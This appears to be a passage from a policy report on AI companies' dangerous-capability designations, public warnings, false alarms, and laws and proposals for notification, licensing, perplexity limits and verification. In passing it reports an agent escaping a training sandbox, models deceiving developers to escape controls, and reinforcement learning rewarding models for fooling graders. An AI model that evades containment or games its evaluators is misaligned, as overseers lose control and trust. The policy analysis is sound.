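The WHO's Phase 6 described how widely a virus was spreading, not how ill it made people. Critics accused the WHO of removing references to severity from its guidelines in April 2009, just as the outbreak began. IP-Watch's *Committee examines undue influence, coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010) reports that the WHO denied this. Either way, a declaration can meet its criteria and still seem exaggerated if the public thinks the level measures something else.

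The same could happen to AI companies. A capability threshold measures what a model can do, but most people want to know how much harm to expect. If a few months passed without apparent harm, someone who knew only that OpenAI had called Astra "Critical" could reasonably conclude that the company had been exaggerating.

#### What a level needs

The table compares the two scales with the designations of AI companies.

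| | Terror colours | Pandemic phases | Company designations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the level measures | Risk of an attack, as judged by officials | Geographic spread of a virus | Ability of a model |
| Instruction to others | Fairly clear for institutions, vague for the public | In many national plans | Usually none |
| Who has to respond | Emergency services and agencies | Mainly health authorities | The company itself |
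| Who issues it | A government whose agencies sometimes disagreed | An international body that critics accused of moving the line | The company that sells the model |

The colour-coded terror alerts are the best evidence that a clear instruction matters. The same government issued the same alert level to two audiences, and only the one that knew what to do responded well. The comparison isn't perfect, because that audience, the emergency services, also had training and a duty to respond. The pandemic phases suggest that a prepared plan and a named responder can produce action even when people dispute the criteria, but the dispute may make people less willing to trust the next declaration.

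A trusted issuer is probably the hardest of these for an AI company to supply, because the company is also selling the model. The British financial authorities had all three advantages when they wrote to firms about AI and hacking in May 2026. They had a duty to supervise those firms, the firms knew they had to respond, and the advice was to improve existing defences.

### What false alarms do to trust

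Many of the models that companies designate as a precaution will not have crossed the threshold. Acting early may still be right for the company, but it could lead everyone else to ignore the announcements.

Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms and the rate varies from place to place. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, controlling for other influences on casualties. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%.

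The effect is not certain. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). People's estimates of how often warnings were false didn't correlate with the actual rate in their county, and the actual rate didn't predict whether they took shelter. This is hard to reconcile with the finding on casualties, although the survey measured what people reported about themselves. Together, the two studies suggest that false alarms can do harm, but not that people count them accurately and stop listening after a fixed number.

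Only part of this research carries over to AI. People in a tornado's path know within the hour whether it has hit them, but the public may never learn whether a company was right to designate a model as a biological risk. The model could have the dangerous ability while safeguards, or a lack of willing attackers, prevent any harm. People would then see only that the company gave a warning and nothing happened.

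How much trust a company should lose depends on what people expected to see. Suppose an official starts out 50% confident that a company's designations identify real dangers. If they do, the official expects a 10% chance of visible harm after each one, because the safeguards usually work. If they don't, no harm will follow. After five designations without harm, the official's confidence should fall to 0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 1), or about 37%. If the official had expected an 80% chance of visible harm instead of 10%, it should fall to about 0.03%.

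A company can therefore protect its credibility by explaining beforehand that a successful response may look like a false alarm, and by reporting afterwards what further testing found. The American task force similarly urged the government to tell the public after each terror alert what the situation was. AI companies have some practice at such explanations. Anthropic, for example, distinguished between treating Claude Opus 4 as dangerous and having shown that it was, but headlines easily omit such a distinction.

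### Why visible harm moves policy, and when it does not

Political scientists have studied a different sort of signal: disasters that force an issue onto the agenda. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three "streams" that develop more or less separately: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the public mood. Major change becomes likely when someone joins all three during a short "policy window". A disaster can open the window by making a problem impossible to ignore, but it can't provide the proposal or the votes.

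Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines these "focusing events" as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm, or reveal the possibility of greater harm, to a particular place or group, and that the public and officials learn about at about the same time. Such an event gives victims a reason to organise and leaves defenders of existing policy less time to prepare an answer.

A designation meets some of these conditions because it is sudden and may reveal the potential for great harm. But it has no victims, and the company controls the evidence, the timing and usually the first explanation. The Hugging Face incident had an identifiable victim, and members of Congress introduced a bill linked to the incident. OpenAI's designation of Astra appears to have produced no bill of its own. One pair of events is weak evidence, but the difference is what Birkland's account would predict.

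The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill changed the law. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Seventeen months later it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which also required new tankers to have double hulls. Legislators already knew that tankers could leak, but the spill gave environmental groups powerful images and made existing proposals much harder to block.

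#### Disasters that change little

Even terrible harm does not always lead a government to act. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, 54 of the 100 US senators voted for wider background checks on gun buyers, but the proposal needed 60 votes. The harm was clear, and supporters had a specific proposal that was popular with the public, but the politics, in Kingdon's sense, were missing.

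In other cases nobody is ready to use the window for action. Birkland found that after earthquakes, an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for measures to reduce the damage next time. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress talked more about relief for the victims. What legislators learn from a disaster therefore doesn't depend only on how much it destroys.

A milder disaster than people feared may also reassure them. The committee that reviewed the H1N1 response warned bluntly of this danger in the World Health Organization's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). Its chair, Harvey Fineberg, wrote that "we were lucky this time" and that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. Many countries were unprepared when Covid-19 arrived less than nine years later. The committee could point to a real pandemic and to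 evidence its own experts had gathered, but its warning didn't lead to enough preparation.

These findings carry over best to hacking, where smaller attacks can cause visible harm before a catastrophe and the victims can demand better defences. They offer much less reassurance about biology and automated research. The first clear harm from an engineered pandemic could be enormous, and faster AI research might have no recognisable victims until it contributed to some other disaster. Thresholds exist partly so that people can act before such harm occurs.

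A disaster would also draw attention to its own cause. After a major AI-enabled attack on banks, legislators would probably write rules about hacking and bank security, but they might not regulate automated research. Advocates of broader rules would need to have drafted them and found supporters beforehand, as advocates of oil-spill legislation had done by 1989.

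## Laws and proposals that tie outside action to a threshold

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union, California or New York, and no US federal law, requires a government to protect anyone when a model crosses a company's threshold for biology, hacking or automated research. Existing laws mostly put duties on the companies, usually triggered by the amount of computing used in training, the size of the company, or an incident that has already happened. Several proposals would change this, ranging from a duty to notify the authorities to an agreed limit on how capable models may become.

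### The law in December 2026

| Measure | What triggers a duty | What the company must do | How soon | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Two weeks for the notice, "without undue delay" for incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
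| EU Code of Practice | Signing the code, which is voluntary | Define risk tiers, report on each model before release, report incidents | 2 to 15 days after an incident, depending on the harm | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with the heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
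| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | 72 hours for incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Advanced hacking ability | Nothing compulsory | 30-day review, if the company agrees | None |

The EU AI Act comes closest to using capability as a trigger. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can designate a model even if it used less computing power than the Act's threshold, for instance after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. But because the test compares a model with other models rather than with what an attacker needs, a model could count as a systemic risk without being able to help anyone make a weapon.

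The Act's penalties are also the only large ones. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to impose such fines. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories define their own risk tiers in terms of capabilities, estimate when they will reach the next tier, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it in the EU. OpenAI signed the code, so the AI Office should have received a confidential report on Astra before Europeans could use it. The code does not require the AI Office to pass a warning on to hospitals or banks.

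California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework with their own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it can be fined for breaking its own rules. California and New York both define catastrophic risk by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026).

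California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", such as a catastrophic harm that has happened or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows increased danger. Crossing a threshold is not such an incident, so OpenAI's designation of Astra would not by itself have required a report. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Officials might learn of a crossing from these summaries, but perhaps not until months later.

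The next table covers the other side of the relationship, which is what officials have to do.

| Measure | Must a government act when a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold? | What officials must or may do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | The Commission must keep a public list of systemic-risk models, and may order a company to act |
| SB 53 | No | The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports and, from 2027, publish an annual summary |
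| RAISE Act | No | A new state office will receive incident reports |
| US executive order | No | Agencies had to improve their own defences, whatever any particular model could do |
| US export controls | No | The Commerce Department may require a licence, as it did for Anthropic in June |

Securities law may have done more than any of these measures to make a threshold crossing public. It is probably the reason Anthropic's determination on automated research appeared in its prospectus. But securities rules protect investors and don't require any official to respond to the danger.

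#### Federal plans in the United States

Trump's June executive order on AI gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials finished the accompanying test framework by their 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents or say when companies would use it. Officials still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains a capability threshold.

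On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: controls on each model, an internal team that tests the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

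Congress has produced several plans but no law. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft released in June, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026) says that another House bill, H.R. 9925 or the FRONTIER Act, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for advanced AI models. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a framework for "catastrophic" risks that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed in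 October, and a House draft that would make it easier to sue developers.

The June draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. A similar law from Congress could suspend the California and New York rules before anyone knew whether the federal replacement worked.

### Common thresholds for every company

Anterola and colleagues want every frontier company to meet the same minimum threshold, measured in the same way, though companies could still set stricter ones. At present, a company can use a weaker or vaguer threshold than its rivals while claiming a similar safety commitment, which pressures the others to relax theirs.

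For hacking and biology, the proposal translates each company's wording into expected harm. For a given type of attack,

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the average harm from a success. The harm added by AI is the total with AI minus the total without it. Anterola and colleagues then multiply by a number for how the company releases the model. This is 1 for ordinary public access, less for vetted users, and possibly more than 1 for open weights, since people can copy those and strip out the safeguards.

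Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $2 million, for an expected harm of $200 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises to $600 million, of which the model added $400 million. Restricting the model to vetted users would cut the added harm to $80 million if the multiplier for restricted access is 0.2. Publishing the weights, with a multiplier of 1.5, would raise the added harm to $600 million.

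Because an attack has several steps, its overall success rate can change faster than the success rate of each step. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has about a 3% chance. If a model raises the chance for each step to 60%, the overall chance rises to about 8%, 2.5 times as high. A benchmark that tests a single step could therefore make an improvement look much smaller than its effect on a whole attack.

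This approach is attractive because it takes into account a company's release plan as well as its model's ability, so a weaker model with open weights could reach the limit before a stronger but guarded one. It also gives auditors specific numbers to dispute, but those numbers are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of harm a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A limit set at 1% of that harm could be anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion. The other values in their cyber model are their own provisional judgements, which they would replace with values based on expert surveys, incident data and audits.

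They also found that current thresholds are easier to harmonise at some levels than others:

- OpenAI's High threshold for hacking and Google DeepMind's critical level describe roughly the same harm, so a common version looks feasible.
- OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking has no equivalent at the other two companies. Anthropic's earlier policy put off setting a cyber threshold, and version 3 dropped the category.
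- In biology, the evidence was too thin for a defensible number, and the main result was a list of what evidence is missing.
- For automated research, they propose measuring the rate of AI progress, establishing a baseline, and checking whether a new model breaks the trend.

The method therefore works worst where the companies' thresholds have mattered most. It can't yet provide a common threshold for biology or for the level Astra reached. The automated-research version would face the problem METR had at Anthropic, where different reasonable choices about the data gave very different estimates of the acceleration.

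### A duty to notify the authorities

A notification law would require a company to tell a named authority when it concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, or can't rule out that it has. This is the least expensive proposal, and it would be useful even if the company's safeguards were excellent. A financial regulator that heard about a new hacking ability several weeks before release could warn banks to patch their systems without having to decide whether the model was safe to sell.

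The main objection to a duty that begins when a company concludes its model has crossed a threshold is that the company can avoid the duty by not reaching that conclusion. US securities rules show one way to limit this problem. A listed company must disclose a material cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay. A threshold law could require companies to test their models on a fixed schedule and, after worrying results, to decide within a set time whether a model has crossed the threshold.

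The receiving authority could also file the notice and do nothing, so the law would have to give officials a task and a deadline for the notice to have much effect. Private-sector respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues only mildly favoured notification even without such a task, so companies might resist a law that included one.

### Licences and the power to block a release

Senate negotiators are considering a stronger bill, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain advanced models that it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. As of September 2026, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about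 how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

If a government only has the power to block releases, a company can release its model unless officials stop it, whereas a company that needs a licence has to wait for approval. An agency with too few experts would therefore block hardly any models if it only had a blocking power, but would delay every release if it had to issue licences.

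At its best, either system would let someone other than the developer decide whether the safeguards are good enough. It would also give companies clearer rights than Anthropic had in June, when the Commerce Department restricted its models under export rules that may not have applied. The most serious objection is that a company can use a model internally for months, and thieves can steal its weights, before anyone applies to release it. For automated research in particular, most of the danger the threshold covers comes from the company's own use of the model.

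Officials could also use the power for political reasons, which may have influenced the June order. A right to go to court helps, but a lawsuit could easily last longer than a model stays at the frontier.

### Rules that tighten as models improve

Anthropic's planned "regulatory ladder" might start with published risk reports, add outside audits at a higher level of capability, and require approval before release or further training at the highest level. These steps are only examples, because the company had not worked out the actual ones as of February 2026.

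The ladder is a legal version of an if-then commitment, with the same appeal to people who disagree about when a capability will arrive. Officials also wouldn't have to rush to write a new law when a model reached the next step, because the response would already exist.

A law with stepped rules would still need someone to establish which step a model is on. If it were unclear for a year whether a model had crossed a biology threshold, companies and officials could spend that year arguing about whether the next set of rules applied. Future legislators could also remove a step when it became expensive, much as companies have rewritten their own policies, though legislators would at least have to vote on the change publicly.

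### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic promises to delay in some situations if its competitors are careful too. Such a promise protects a company from being the only one to slow down, but it can also lead to deadlock. If two leading companies each promised to make a strong safety case once the other had made one, both could keep their promises without ever making one.

The companies could avoid this by signing the same promise and having it take effect when enough of them have joined. Many treaties work this way, but it is hard to decide who has to join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries, and some of them haven't ratified it. Requiring every frontier developer to join would similarly let the least willing one block the promise, while requiring only the three largest would leave them exposed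 to competition from the fourth.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI argued in November that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules. The company said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a training sandbox.

### Red lines and suspension

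An international red line would prohibit certain abilities or uses of AI everywhere. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a statement published during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, there is no sign of an agreement.

The best argument for a red line is that it would also apply to foreign competitors, who are the usual reason given for not slowing down. But each country would have to trust that the others were complying. Compliance may be hard to verify, because a prohibited training run may look from outside like any other use of a data centre. Nuclear explosions are easier to detect, since seismometers can pick them up from another continent. The wording of a red line also matters more than it did when scientists first proposed lists of them. A ban on any model that substantially increases people's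 ability to design weapons of mass destruction might cover models that Anthropic already sells with safeguards. Governments would then have to order those models withdrawn or redraw the line to permit them.

The bill that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September would suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists. The suspension doesn't depend on capability tests, so nobody could delay it by disputing a test result. It would also give AI companies a strong reason to want the regulator set up quickly. However, it would bind only the United States. And because the suspension depends on whether an agency exists, it could stop work that poses little danger, then allow dangerous work to resume under a regulator not yet ready to judge it.

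### OpenAI's agreed limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed, in an article by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies agree on limits on how capable their models can be (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman expanded on the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that OpenAI should keep building smarter AI but that there must be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

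The suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A language model reads text as a series of tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. For example, if a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 one time and 1/8 the next, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options.

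Perplexity has advantages as a basis for limits. A company can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before building a product or running any hacking tests. It also captures improvements in algorithms that a compute threshold would miss. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra calling it a natural measure for setting limits.

#### What perplexity leaves out

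Mowshowitz thinks the measure is useful but objects that it covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture." On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, including the shift to models that reason step by step. OpenAI also first treated a model as High in biology during those years, and that model might not have crossed a perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4.

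Comparisons between companies are also hard, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first has an average loss of 0.8 and a perplexity of 2.2, while the second has an average loss of 1.0 and a perplexity of 2.7. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this problem, but companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

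Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, welcomed the proposal and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. That shift could make things worse, since reinforcement learning can reward a model for fooling whoever scores its work.

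In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, two years under a cap would still produce roughly one year of ordinary progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies. If a cap led them to put more effort into later training, as Kaplan expects, it would slow them by less than half.

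Even a perfect measure would need a numerical limit, and Altman and Brockman did not propose a first one. They also did not name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty for breaking the limit, but they said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Nobody knows which dangerous abilities appear at which perplexity, so a company's model could pass a hacking threshold well before reaching the limit, or reach the limit without gaining any new dangerous ability. Perplexity is therefore better suited to slowing progress in general than to deciding when a particular threat has arrived.

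### One designation under three rules

OpenAI's handling of Astra can be used to compare a notification law, a licensing law and an agreed limit. Imagine the following rules had been in force in August 2026:

- **Notification:** a company has three days to tell the authorities once it can't rule out that a model is Critical, and the authorities then have ten days to warn the operators of important systems.
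- **Licensing:** nobody may release a Critical model without a licence, and the regulator has 60 days to decide on an application.
- **Agreed limit:** companies stop at a set perplexity until an outside evaluator confirms that they can monitor their models.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Notification | Licensing | Agreed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 7 August | Trained Astra | Nothing | Nothing | The evaluator checks Astra's score, and OpenAI stops if it is past the limit |
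| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical | The three days begin | OpenAI may start preparing an application | No change, because the finding was about hacking |
| 10 August | Continued testing | OpenAI's notice is due | Nothing | No change |
| 20 August | Still had many Astra workloads on hold | The authorities' warning to banks and others is due | Nothing | No change |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical | OpenAI updates its notice | OpenAI applies for a licence | No change |
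| 3 September | Released Astra | The release goes ahead | The release would be illegal | The release goes ahead if Astra is within the limit or the evaluator has approved |
| 31 October | Had been selling Astra for eight weeks | No change | The regulator's decision is due | No change |

Notification would have given banks and other organisations two weeks to prepare before the release. However, this depends heavily on which event starts the three-day deadline. If it had started with the designation on 1 September, OpenAI's notice would have been due on 4 September, a day after the model's public release.

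A licence requirement would have delayed the release by up to 58 days, much longer than OpenAI's own slowdown. The delay would also have kept defenders from using Astra to find flaws, unless the law made an exception for them. The requirement would not have limited OpenAI's internal use of the model.

An agreed limit is the only one of these measures that would also have held back OpenAI's competitors. But it might not have affected Astra, and banks would have learned nothing from it about hacking. A government worried about hacking would benefit most from early notice combined with a licence for the riskiest forms of release. The limit is better suited to automated research, where the concern is the overall pace of improvement.

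### The antitrust obstacle

In the United States, AI companies that agree to slow development may be breaking competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some such agreements, including deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by weighing their effects on competition.

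A safety motive may not do much to protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed not to train models past some limit would probably make a very similar argument, that racing leads to unsafe AI.

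How much legal risk the companies run would depend on what they agreed to.

| What companies do | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each publishes its own test scores | Low, unless the scores help them coordinate in other ways |
| They develop shared safety tests | Fairly low, since industries often set common standards |
| They agree on minimum safeguards | Moderate, and higher if the standard shuts out smaller rivals |
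| They agree on a ceiling for capability | High, because it limits what customers can buy |
| They obey a ceiling set by law | Very low |

Pachocki's idea, as Kaplan summarizes it, carries relatively little antitrust risk, because companies could "individually" use the measure and each adopt common limits. A company may lawfully decide by itself to copy a rival. But a public promise to slow down if competitors do the same could look to a regulator like an invitation to collude. Under the White House accord, signatories meet regularly to develop standards, and a president's approval does not protect what they agree there from antitrust claims.

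The government can reduce the antitrust risk for companies that cooperate in several ways. The Justice Department can say in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, although its answer doesn't stop customers from suing. Congress could pass an exemption. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements that give participants a defence against antitrust claims, and officials used it for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Those agreements are meant to support national defence, so the law might cover shared work on cybersecurity more easily than a cap on AI progress.

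Any antitrust exemption for safety cooperation should probably be narrow, because competitors can also use such cooperation to avoid improving. In 1969 the US government accused the major car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case by agreeing not to do so. An exemption for setting safety standards with outside observers present would be much harder to abuse than one for private talks about how fast to release products.

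### Who would verify a crossing

Most of these proposals require someone other than the company to establish what a model can do. This is easiest when the company announces that its model has crossed a threshold, because an evaluator can then try to reproduce the result. AISI did this for Astra, but it reported three months after the designation. A regulator with a 60-day deadline would need results sooner, and therefore access to the model before release.

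A company that has crossed a threshold and said nothing is much harder to catch. An evaluator would need at least the access to internal information that METR had at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to go further and embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk-assessment staff. They would verify safety practices, report incidents, and monitor measures such as how much AI research is done by AI. This is probably the most promising plan for automated research, where the evidence builds up inside the company over months. However, Anthropic would be admitting the evaluators voluntarily and could ask them to leave.

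The auditors in the White House accord have the narrower job of assessing whether a company's controls work. A company with good controls could pass that audit even if its threshold were badly chosen. The audits in the Great American AI Act would have legal force, but holding them twice a year may not be often enough. The stronger Mythos 5 arrived only nine weeks after Mythos Preview, so both could have arrived between two audits.

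A perplexity limit would be simpler to check than a biology threshold. An evaluator could run each company's model on recent, unpublished text, which would have to stay secret because a company could train on it and change the score. The evaluator would also need the model as it was immediately after pretraining, and would have to trust that the company had handed over its best one. For any of these measures, the evaluator should have the right to inspect a company's computers and records, which no American law yet provides.
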